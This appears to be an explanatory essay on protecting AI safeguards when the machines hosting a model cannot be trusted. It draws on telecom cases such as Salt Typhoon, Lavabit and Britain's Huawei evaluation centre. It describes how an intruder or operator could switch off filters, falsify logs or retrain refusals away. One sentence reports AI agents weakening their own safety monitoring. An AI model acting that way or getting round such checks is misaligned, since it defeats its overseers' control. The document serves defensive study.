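# Keeping AI safeguards meaningful when the host infrastructure cannot be trusted

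## AI safeguards and the machines they run on

AI safeguards are protections that companies use to keep people from misusing an AI model and to catch its malfunctions. Some are trained into the model, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, records of who asked for what, and staff who later read some of those records. All of them need computers. A deployed model, meaning one that is answering users' requests, runs on a host, which consists of the computers, chips, system software and networks that the model needs to operate.

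The developer trains the model and sets its safeguards. The host operator runs the machines and is often a different company. The customer, who sends the requests, may be a third party. When another company runs the machines, the developer relies on hardware it does not control. Someone may have broken into those machines, or their operator may have aims of its own.

Suppose a developer serves its model from a data centre in another country, where another company owns the building and runs everything in it. The developer has supplied the model and the filter programs, but its staff remain in their own country and see the service only through a network connection. The model answers 1,000,000 requests a day, or about twelve a second. Nobody can read traffic that fast, so programs check it and people review a small selection afterwards.

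### The path of one request

A technician at a chemical company asks this model how to store a reactive solvent. The question is harmless, but it uses the same terms as some dangerous ones, so the safeguards it passes through have to assess it.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing the request as it crosses the internet, but it normally ends at the data centre, because the programs there need readable text. From that point, the host operator's machines hold the request in readable form.

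A program first checks the account behind each request. It compares the request's key against a list of customers and rejects the request if the account is closed or over its quota. This ties each request to someone whom the developer or host operator can later warn or cut off. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares twenty ways of governing models in service. The four providers it covers are the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). All four identify callers, trace their requests and limit how many they can send. In May 2026, Anthropic's limits ranged from 50 requests a minute on its first tier to 4,000 on its fourth.

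A misuse filter is a program, often an AI model, that reads requests or answers and blocks, reroutes or flags those that break the usage rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes filters that are versions of Claude, the company's AI model. Several can run at once, each looking for one type of harm. When a filter detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer.

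The technician's question passes and reaches the inference server, which runs the trained model to produce an answer. The server holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns a request into a reply. A model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent because training adjusted its weights to make it refuse, and there is no separate refusal program to inspect. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore change the refusals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts contributed to, that people with access to a model's weights can undo its safety training by training it further.

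An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the customer, in case a harmless-looking request has produced harmful text. The host then logs the account, the time, the question, the answer and any flags.

The log matters because the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that checks each exchange alone and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the company's reason for keeping 30 days of traffic, a policy that began with its model Claude Fable 5. For the data centre in the example, 30 days of traffic comes to 30 million entries.

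Human review is the last safeguard. If the filters flag one in a thousand of a million daily requests, reviewers have 1,000 cases a day and the other 999,000 exchanges go unread. A reviewer can clear a false alarm, warn a customer or close an account. Anthropic also uses programs that summarise individual interactions and then search the summaries for signs of trouble across an account, so a reviewer may well start from a program's summary. Reviewers can work in the developer's home country, far from the data centre, but they still base their judgements on what the log contains.

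Some models also take actions, such as running code or sending emails, and these need further layers of safeguards. Bengio and colleagues list sandboxing, which limits what a model can touch, and a human in the loop who approves or overrides its decisions. They have doubts about human oversight because decisions often come too fast for a person to follow, and people tend to trust the system more than it deserves. Ansari adds an off-switch that can suspend a model already in service.

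In the example, the host operator's machines carry out every automatic step on this path, from when the request enters the building until an entry leaves for the reviewers.

### Under the filters, and on the way to them

These programs depend on others that customers never see. Firmware is software inside a hardware component, such as a main board, disk or network card, and it starts the component before any ordinary program runs. A hypervisor is a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and gives each a share of the memory and processor time, so a cloud company can serve many customers from one machine. The host operator's staff use a separate management network to switch servers on and off, reinstall their software and repair them, even when the main system has crashed.

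A misuse filter runs in memory that the hypervisor allocates, on a machine that the firmware started, and it has no independent way to check either. In an ordinary set-up, whoever controls those lower layers can read or change the filter's inputs and outputs.

The developer also has to send the weights and filters to a building abroad, and cryptography helps with this. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit fingerprint from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

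A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. The developer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. The developer calculates the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, even if it passed through people neither side trusts.

The host operator can confirm that the delivery arrived intact, but the developer has a harder time confirming which file the server currently has loaded. If the developer asks the server for a hash, a program on that same server produces the reply, and a dishonest host could have it return the value the developer expects.

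### Three hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs its own servers. It is then also the host operator, and it manages the account check, the filters, the log and the review. Customers may still buy access to such a service through another company. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* offers a version in which the customer pays through Microsoft while Anthropic runs the service on its own infrastructure.

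In the second arrangement, a third-party cloud company hosts the model. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers many developers' models, is a well-documented example. AWS runs the whole service inside its own security boundary. According to AWS's *Security* guidance, the developers have no access to customers' prompts or to the service logs. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that they also cannot enter the accounts in which AWS deploys their models. These restrictions protect customers' privacy, as AWS says, but they also prevent a developer from observing its own model in service.

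Anthropic relies on the cloud company even for human review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the filters flag. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access to the models, but AWS's *Data retention* states that Anthropic does not receive the content. A customer whose account forbids retention gets an error message instead of an answer, unless it has an exemption. AWS stores the records in the region where it processed the request.

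Cloud services divide the work between companies in several ways. AWS customers can also use Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, according to its *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Microsoft's customers have an intermediate option, in which Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure. According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), that infrastructure handles incoming requests, the programs that receive them and the computation on graphics processors. The data centre abroad is a similar arrangement, in which one company runs the model's software and another owns the machines, but the machines are also in another country.

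In the third arrangement, the model runs on the customer's premises. A hospital or ministry may want this so that sensitive data never leaves the building. The clearest case is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues list control over private data as a benefit of such models, along with cheaper research and easier adaptation to small languages. But the developer cannot recall the weights or make users adopt a fix, and can do little to monitor how they use the model. Filters and logs exist on the customer's machines only if the customer installs them.

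A single safeguard can also span more than one of these arrangements. Under the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, the log can sit in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic operates the automated detection, and the flags go to the customer's staff. More than 100 companies helped with the design, and many of them wanted custody of their data. Whether the detection still works if the log's holder misbehaves is a separate question, which a bank worried about stolen passwords has less reason to raise.

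### How well the safeguards work

Evidence that AI safeguards work is thin even when the machines running them can be trusted. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that evidence of their effectiveness across the varied real-world uses of AI is limited. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, which makes it hard for outsiders to fill this gap in the evidence. The usual response is defence in depth, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that if one misses a harmful request, the next may block it.

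In an earlier update to the same review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The success rate had been falling, and filters have since improved. The 2026 review covered work published before December 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which came out a month later, describes a filter system from Anthropic that testers attacked for more than 1,700 hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would consistently draw out highly detailed answers to all the test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system also needed less than a fortieth of the extra computing that one of its predecessors did, so saving computing is now a weaker reason to leave such filters out.

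But the attackers in these tests had only a customer's access. They could send text to the system and read its replies, while the host ran the filters as their makers had written them. A good score under those conditions is useful, since most people who misuse AI systems are customers too, but it doesn't measure what happens when the attacker owns the server.

Ansari did consider that attacker. Of the twenty mechanisms compared, fifteen already have a commercial basis in production. In Ansari's assessment, that readiness holds only while the deployer (the organisation that serves the model, close to what a host operator is here) cooperates and the user has low to medium capabilities. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that is itself the deployer. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second rater re-scored only the readiness of seven mechanisms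 and agreed exactly on five, so the ratings against each type of attacker should carry less weight than an experiment would.

Still, tracing the technician's question through the system makes the verdict easy to believe. The filters are programs on the host, the log is a file on its disks, and the refusals depend on numbers in its memory. The reviewers are people, but they rely on the host for everything they read. Since each safeguard is software on the host or relies on such software, it is unclear what protection remains when the host cannot be trusted.

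## What it means not to trust the host

A host is untrusted for a given safeguard when the people relying on that safeguard cannot rule out that someone who controls the host will use that control against them. A server that nobody has broken into, and that has run for years exactly as its operator promised, can still be untrusted, because a developer in another country cannot tell it apart from a server whose operator is lying. In practice, the developer stops accepting the host's reports about itself as proof.

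Trust also depends on who is relying on the host and for what. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may have good reason to trust them, while the model's developer has no reason to. On Amazon Bedrock, customers rely on AWS to keep their prompts from the developer, and the developer relies on AWS to keep records that the developer never sees. AWS could keep the prompts private but fail to maintain the records properly.

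### Breached operators and hostile ones

In 2024, security staff at the US mobile carrier T-Mobile spent months looking for signs of intruders. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues finally cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. T-Mobile was an honest operator whose staff wanted the intruders out and could physically reach the machine. Intruders facing such an operator have to hide, which limits how much they can alter before somebody notices.

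A hostile operator does not have to hide from its own staff. It can prepare for inspections and keep its false answers consistent, since its staff write them. An operator's internal investigation is therefore valuable if the operator is honest but nearly worthless if it is hostile. A dishonest employee at an honest company is an intermediate case, because they have an insider's access but must hide from colleagues.

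It also matters whether an intruder can only read things or can alter them too. If an intruder only copies the traffic, the chemical company loses its secrets, but the filters still work as before and the log is still accurate. An intruder who can alter things can switch off a filter and then delete the log entry that would have revealed it. Read access can also let an intruder alter things, because some of what a host holds gives control over something else. An intruder who reads an administrator's password can soon alter whatever that administrator can. One who copies a model's weights can run the model elsewhere without filters and train its refusals away.

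### Degrees of control

An intruder may control very little of a host or nearly all of it. The usual way to order the possibilities is by depth, from the network around the machines down to the chips inside them.

| Level | What an intruder there can see | What an intruder there can change |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Who connects, when and how much they send; content only where nothing encrypts it | Delivery of traffic; content only where nothing protects it |
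| Administrators' accounts | Whatever the account may open, often including logs and settings | Programs, settings and records within the account's permissions |
| Hypervisor | In an ordinary set-up, the memory of every virtual computer on the machine | Running programs and their data, from beneath those programs |
| Firmware | Much of what passes through the component | What the machine loads when it starts, sometimes even after staff reinstall the system |
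| Physical access | Unencrypted disks and some signals between components | Parts, cables and power |
| Altered chips | Whatever the chip processes | Results that all the software above takes for granted |

Someone who controls a deeper level of a machine can usually do anything an intruder at a shallower level can, and is harder to detect. One exception is that some processors encrypt memory to keep the hypervisor out, although researchers with physical access to the machine have bypassed such protections.

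However, how deep a compromise goes does not reliably predict the total damage. Altering a chip requires access to a factory or a delivery, and it may affect only the servers that contain that chip. Stealing an administrator's password is much easier and may give access to every server in the building.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a safeguard is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. The term goes back to US military standards of the 1980s. "Trusted" here means that a component can break the protection if it misbehaves, whether or not users have any grounds for confidence in it. Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small, because a component outside it can misbehave without breaking the protection.

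The misuse filter that read the technician's question depends on its own code, the operating system, the hypervisor, the firmware, the processor, and everyone with an administrator's account on any of them. Checking the signature on a delivery of weights depends on far less. The developer must have kept its private key secret, the checker must have the right public key, and the computer that does the check must work properly. The check works even if the networks and couriers that carried the file can't be trusted.

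Shared components also weaken defence in depth. In an invented example, two filters each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, so together they miss one in a hundred. If there is also a 5% chance that an intruder controls the hypervisor under both and has switched them off, the chance that a harmful request gets through rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. A third, equally good filter on the same machine reduces this only to about 5.1%. Adding more filters there can't bring it below 5%, because they all depend on the same hypervisor.

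A filter is also unlikely to detect tampering in the layers beneath it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, presents a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack located at another. Chu's seven layers cover the software and governance of AI agents, and the survey leaves out the physical security of hardware, but the same reasoning applies there. A check responds only to its input, so if tampering elsewhere leaves that input unchanged, the check gives the same answer as before. Real intrusions are seldom so well hidden, because stolen data has to leave the building somehow, which gives defenders a chance to detect them.

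Assessing any safeguard on a host means asking what must be trustworthy for it to work, whether a failure of any of those things would be visible, and to whom. If only the host operator can see the failure, that visibility is of little use to a developer who doubts the operator.

### Salt Typhoon

Telephone companies have faced these questions for longer than AI companies have. Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that it broke into at least nine major US telecoms and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. It targeted the phones of leading politicians, including then-presidential candidate Donald Trump. Digital Watch's *Global agencies and the FBI issue a warning on Salt Typhoon operations* includes companies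 beyond the big carriers and puts the total at more than 200 in the US. It also mentions 80 countries.

The fullest official account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with agencies from twelve other countries. The agencies date the activity to at least 2021, link it to Chinese firms that serve the country's army and intelligence services, and say it only partly overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon. The intruders concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks. The flaws listed in the advisory were in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, so limits on high-risk vendors from China would not have removed them. The flaws were also publicly known, and the agencies had not seen the intruders use any that were unknown to the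 manufacturer.

The intruders were hard to find partly because the routers are often difficult to monitor, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025), the US body that helps defend civilian networks. The intruders also often changed the firmware and settings to avoid detection. Some of their methods could mislead the carriers by making the intruders' actions appear in the logs as if they came from inside the network. In August 2025, the agencies still described how the intruders first got in as a critical gap in their knowledge.

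The group also reached lawful-intercept systems, the equipment carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA announced in November 2024 that the hackers had copied some information covered by such court orders. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* includes advice to replace every credential tied to interception equipment. Phone owners could not have noticed any of this, because their phones kept working normally.

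Outsiders were slow to learn even about the general weakness. Gallagher describes a June 2022 report for CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US networks. The agency kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have let Congress act in time to prevent the intrusions, but that is hard to establish. One weakness in the report was an old telephone signalling protocol. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used it for some early reconnaissance, but that official and a second one said the hackers did not get in that way.

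In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, an FBI official responsible for cyber intelligence, said the group still posed a broad threat to American government and business, CyberScoop (2026) reported.

### One contractor and one key

Intruders can get into a well-defended company through its suppliers. Managed service providers run computer systems for other companies, so they hold administrator accounts on their clients' machines. APT10, a group that British and American officials tie to China's Ministry of State Security, broke into several of these providers and then into their clients' systems. The consultancy PwC and the defence company BAE Systems made the campaign public in April 2017, in *Operation Cloud Hopper*. The campaign had been running since at least 2016, and US prosecutors later dated its start to about 2014. They said the breach of one provider affected clients in at least twelve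 countries.

This could last so long because a login by a provider's administrator looks normal to the client's staff. The client's trusted computing base included every administrator at the provider, and few clients could have listed them. An AI host is vulnerable to the same problem if its operator hires a contractor to maintain the servers, and the developer may not know who the contractor is.

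The trusted part can also be a single file. In 2023, hackers who Microsoft says are based in China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. They used the key to forge the digital passes that Microsoft's email service accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The service checked the signatures and accepted them because they were made with the real key, but a signature cannot show whether the key's owner made it.

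The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, examined the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It was paying for an expensive licence that included detailed records of access to messages, and its staff had written their own alert to search them. Customers on cheaper licences could not see those records, although Microsoft later gave more of them access. Microsoft's logs did not go back far enough to show how or when the key was stolen, and the board found that the company still did not know.

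Only customers who had paid for the records and thought to check them could see the failure. The records were stored on Microsoft's own machines, and they were useful because Microsoft was an honest operator and the hackers had not tampered with them. If the operator had been hostile, the State Department would have been searching records that its adversary had written.

### Why the management network ranks so high

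Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) studied how an attacker could do the most harm to the country's telephone and internet networks, and published a summary in 2020. It identified five high-risk areas:

- the management network, through which staff control the equipment;
- the international signalling links between carriers;
- virtualised networks, where software on shared computers replaces dedicated equipment;
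- the supply chain;
- the loss of the national ability to run and secure the networks, if the country comes to depend too heavily on foreign suppliers.

The analysis had legal consequences in the UK, where the government's code of practice for telecoms security takes its technical content from guidance the NCSC wrote after this work.

The management network is on the list because it gives control of so many machines. An ordinary customer's connection leads to only a few, and each should reject any attempt to change its settings. Administrators need to change settings on thousands of machines, often remotely and during a breakdown, so the equipment accepts their commands. An attacker who takes over their tools can use commands that look like routine work to copy traffic across the whole network, or to shut down service on all the machines at once when they might otherwise fail one at a time.

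The same is true in the data centre that hosts the AI model. Its operator may put the filters on one group of servers and the logs on another, so that a break-in at the first leaves the second intact. That separation gives little protection if one administrator's account can reinstall both. A developer may learn more about the risk from how many people have such accounts, and whether any of them can act alone, than from the quality of any single filter.

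### AI-assisted intrusions

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a clear increase since September in attacks that use AI. The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new. AI lets attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost against organisations that have neglected ordinary precautions.

The router intrusions also needed only known weaknesses, so this is limited comfort. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in early November that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a scale that was once unimaginable. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports Horne's remark that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Linux is the operating system on most of the world's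 servers. Each fix helps a host only after its operator installs it, and a developer abroad usually has to take the operator's word that this has happened.

On 5 December, the FBI issued its own warning about AI-assisted campaigns, which had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that hackers with ties to China were probably behind recent AI-assisted intrusions into sensitive networks that the CIA and the FBI use (Political Wire, 2026, *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies*). The attribution is tentative, but if intruders can get into networks like these, a developer should not assume that a commercial data centre is free of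 them merely because its operator is competent and well-meaning.

The threat to a host can also come from the model running on it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring.

### An honest operator under orders

The hardest case for the definition is a well-meaning operator that has suffered no break-in but that a government can force to act. Lavabit, a small American email company, was in this position in 2013. Investigators wanted data about one user, and a court ordered the company to hand over the private encryption keys that protected all its customers' traffic. The orders also barred the owner, Ladar Levison, from telling customers. Levison gave up the keys and then closed the service, saying publicly that the law did not allow him to explain why.

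Lavabit's good intentions would have made no difference to its customers for as long as it complied and kept running, because they could not have told its servers from those of a company that had chosen to spy on them. The definition depends on what the people relying on a host can rule out, so such a host is untrusted with respect to its own government. It may still be trustworthy with respect to criminals or other governments.

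Every government has some power to compel companies, so on this reading no host is trusted, but the risk varies between countries. Many legal systems allow orders to disclose data more readily than orders to change a filter or falsify a log, which require the operator to alter the system rather than only read from it. An operator that can go to court, or at least publish the number of orders it receives, gives outsiders some chance of noticing. Secrecy orders prevent the operator, who is best placed to warn outsiders, from doing so.

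Ownership by a foreign state makes the same worry stronger, but it does not show what an operator has done. A congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One firm's network appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, so traffic to those servers could cross it, but this does not show that the firm knew about the traffic or helped.

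Legal powers can also create openings for people with no legal authority. A 1994 law requires American carriers to build wiretapping systems, and the hacking group Salt Typhoon got into those systems. If an AI host built a way for its government to read customers' requests, the trusted computing base would have to include that system and everyone who can operate it.

If the worry is the data centre's government, the developer in the example can keep a second copy of the log at home, where that government cannot easily alter it. A copy at home offers no such protection against the developer's own government, so if that is the worry, the customer would need to keep one somewhere else.

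## What Britain's Huawei evaluation centre could and could not certify

The Chinese manufacturer Huawei has supplied equipment to British telephone and internet companies for many years, and the British government has treated it as a higher-risk supplier from the start. Officials did not want to rely on Huawei's own account of what its equipment did, so in November 2010, under an agreement with the government, the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists read its source code and tested its products.

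In an evaluation regime, a body examines a vendor's products and reports how far others can rely on them. The Banbury centre is the best-documented example, because its Oversight Board published seven detailed reports between 2015 and 2021. Its staff had source code, their own copies of the equipment and help from Huawei's engineers, and the government could press Huawei to fix problems. An AI developer could expect far less access from a foreign company that hosts its model. If the centre's staff could not settle a question by inspection, a developer with only a network connection is unlikely to.

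### A laboratory owned by the company it examined

Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, while GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, directed its technical work. The NCSC, which GCHQ set up in 2016, later took over that role. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits usually worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it.

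Huawei employed the staff who evaluated its products. In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that they could be independent enough and recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the question that December and disagreed. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he accepted that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest, but argued that it was the best way to keep full access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Confidentiality agreements between Huawei and its hundreds of suppliers would have limited outsiders' access.

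Darroch recommended closer supervision, with GCHQ leading the appointment of senior staff and a new Oversight Board checking the centre's performance and independence. The Board began work in 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments and network operators. The members agreed their reports unanimously, so the harsh criticism in later reports is hard to dismiss as hostility to Huawei.

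Every year, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work without undue influence from Huawei's headquarters. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to examine and the reporting of results. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* explains that the Board left several subjects out of the audit, including the technical competence of the staff, the quality of their testing and access to the centre's building and computers. A clean audit therefore meant that the evaluators were free to report what they found, but did not show that they were finding enough. The NCSC judged that itself when it reviewed the staff's technical competence, although it also chaired the Board and approved the centre's programme of work.

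Even that freedom depended on Huawei's cooperation. The centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while the operators prepared, and it did so in 2019. The auditors found that three reports that year had reached Huawei first, though all concerned low-impact issues. In 2020, Huawei delivered six of nine hardware requests late, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine. The HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the late deliveries did no harm, but it insisted in its *Annual Report 2021* that no contract or negotiation should constrain the NCSC's choice of products.

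### Thirty-nine people and five base stations

The centre ran two main kinds of test. In a product evaluation, staff examined one product by itself, mostly with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they imitated part of an operator's network, using the operator's settings where possible, and looked for weaknesses in how the products worked together. Solution evaluations took much longer. In 2019, the centre completed 42 product evaluations and four solution evaluations.

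The centre had 39 staff at the end of that year, and hiring more was difficult. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2016), it received 359 applications between April and December 2015 and gained eight recruits. Many applicants could not meet the security clearance requirements, and those who could were in demand elsewhere.

The NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years. Huawei's way of releasing software made this harder. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network by radio. Huawei's patches had changed so much of the software that the centre had to analyse each version separately. Huawei maintained that the versions all came from one global product line, but the Board saw no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on tests from other countries.

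### From source code to installed software

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, the file of instructions that a machine runs. Evaluators learn most from the source code because a large binary is very hard to follow, but telephone companies install the binary. If Huawei had built its products from different source code than it gave the centre, the evaluators might have been studying software that no telephone company used.

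Binary equivalence is proof that the software installed in the field is what results from building the source code that the evaluators inspected. In outline, establishing it takes five steps:

1. The vendor hands over the complete source code for a release, along with the compilers, scripts and outside components that it used to build the product.
2. The evaluators build the product themselves in their own laboratory.
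3. They compare the resulting binary with the version that the vendor released to customers.
4. They find an explanation for every difference.
5. They or the operator confirm that the equipment in the network has that released version installed.

The fourth step is necessary because two builds may differ slightly even if nobody has tampered with them, for instance if the compiler writes the date into the file. Comparing cryptographic hashes would show only that the files differed. Some of Huawei's tools could also produce different binaries from the same source code, so the evaluators had to work out which differences were harmless.

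They first attempted this in 2011 and failed. Huawei's delivery team had sent only the source code for features that British operators had bought. That may have been an innocent way of preparing a delivery, but it left the evaluators reading incomplete code for years. In December 2016, Huawei promised to supply full code and to make binary equivalence possible for all its products. It redelivered the code in 2017, three months ahead of schedule. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

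With the full code, the evaluators also found that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own releases. The centre and Huawei chose four products to try rebuilding. By the 2018 report, they had rebuilt one, a piece of broadband equipment, and verified its link to the source code. They expected operators to install it soon, but a year later no British operator had been able to install it, because that version depended on other versions that their networks did not have.

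The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* traces the problem to the computers on which Huawei built its software. Many contained code left over from earlier builds, and some of the tools were long out of date. The Board doubted whether the trial was worth continuing and wanted Huawei to redesign the whole process. It noted that ordinary good practice in a well-run software company produces a traceable link between source and binary as a side effect.

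The centre had verified eight product builds by the end of 2019. The Board called the work "a bespoke project" because Huawei was making a special effort for Britain and had not changed its usual process. The eight builds covered at most eight of the 42 products evaluated that year, so more than thirty evaluations lacked a verified link between the source code and the shipped software. Huawei promised binary equivalence for every official release of its British network products from December 2020. During 2020, it supplied eight builds that met the standard, as planned.

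A matching build links a binary to its source code, but the Board stressed that this link is not evidence of quality or security, because bad source code produces an equally bad binary. The proof also depends on a trustworthy compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a hidden function that appears nowhere in the source code. Evaluators who use the vendor's compiler could reproduce that function in their own build and find a perfect match.

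An AI developer could use the same method to show that a misuse filter was built from source code its staff had reviewed. It would still need to know that the server abroad was running that filter. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about the software it has loaded, is meant to show this.

### Flaws, repairs and old parts

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the rise to better testing and some particularly badly written components, so the increase does not show that the products were getting worse.

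For example, the evaluators compared the copies of OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted connections, in two releases of Huawei's 4G base-station software. The first release contained 70 complete copies in four versions, so anyone fixing a flaw would have had to find every affected copy. The later release had only six complete copies, a real improvement, but it also appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

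Huawei also had rules about functions that copy data in memory, because older versions of these functions are a common source of security flaws. On one board that handled outside traffic, about 11% of the direct calls to the main group of copying functions still used unsafe versions. In some of the source code, programmers had redefined a safe function's name to run an unsafe one, so the rest of the code appeared to follow the rules. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

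In 2019, the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines, and operators had to take emergency measures to limit the risk. Huawei issued a patch within the agreed time, but it added a command that could switch off the product's extra layers of defence. The Board blamed poor repair processes and a complete lack of security awareness. That is plausible, but a saboteur might have added the same command.

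Replacing old components took longest. Many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system from another company, in which a flaw in any one program could expose all the others. Mainstream support for it was due to end in 2020, well before some of the products reached the end of their lives. The NCSC discovered this during a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017, and work in the networks began 18 months later. By December 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life and left the repair plan without being fixed. A quarter still needed work at the start of 2021, more than three years after the discovery.

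The NCSC believed that the defects came from failures of basic engineering rather than Chinese state interference, and that many kinds of attacker could exploit them. As far as it knew, nobody had exploited the 2019 defects in Britain. It partly credited the design of most operators' networks, which made it hard for an attacker to communicate with equipment that was not publicly accessible.

This protection came from the operators, whom the government broadly trusted even though it doubted their supplier. They could place a suspect product behind other equipment and monitor what it sent. If a developer distrusts the operator of the foreign data centre where its model runs, it has no such trusted party to protect it.

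### From "sufficiently mitigated" to limited assurance

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security from Huawei's involvement in critical networks were "sufficiently mitigated". The Board repeated this conclusion in 2016 and 2017, and wrote in 2016 that the early work on binary equivalence "shows promise". In 2018, for the first time, it offered only "limited assurance".

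| Year of work | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Binary equivalence | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 4 | Early work only | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | 3 | One product, not yet in use | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Trial of four products unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | Eight builds | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | Eight builds | No overall improvement in product quality |

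The fall in 2020 was largely due to the pandemic, because staff could do their core work only inside the secure building.

There is little sign that the products suddenly became worse between 2016 and 2018. GCHQ had reported fewer basic errors in 2016, although the code was still below the standard of good industry practice. The attempt to match source and binary had already failed in 2011. But by 2018 the Board knew how deep the problems in Huawei's engineering went and had learned about the old operating system. The verdicts were most reassuring during the years when the evaluators were working from incomplete source code.

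The Board gave only "limited assurance" because it could not be confident that Huawei would keep its products, over the long term, in a condition that allowed operators to manage the risks. It said that the networks were no more vulnerable than before. It could give even limited assurance only because the centre had made the existing defects fairly well understood. The NCSC could direct Huawei to repair particular products if necessary, but it did not regard this as a sustainable way to run a network.

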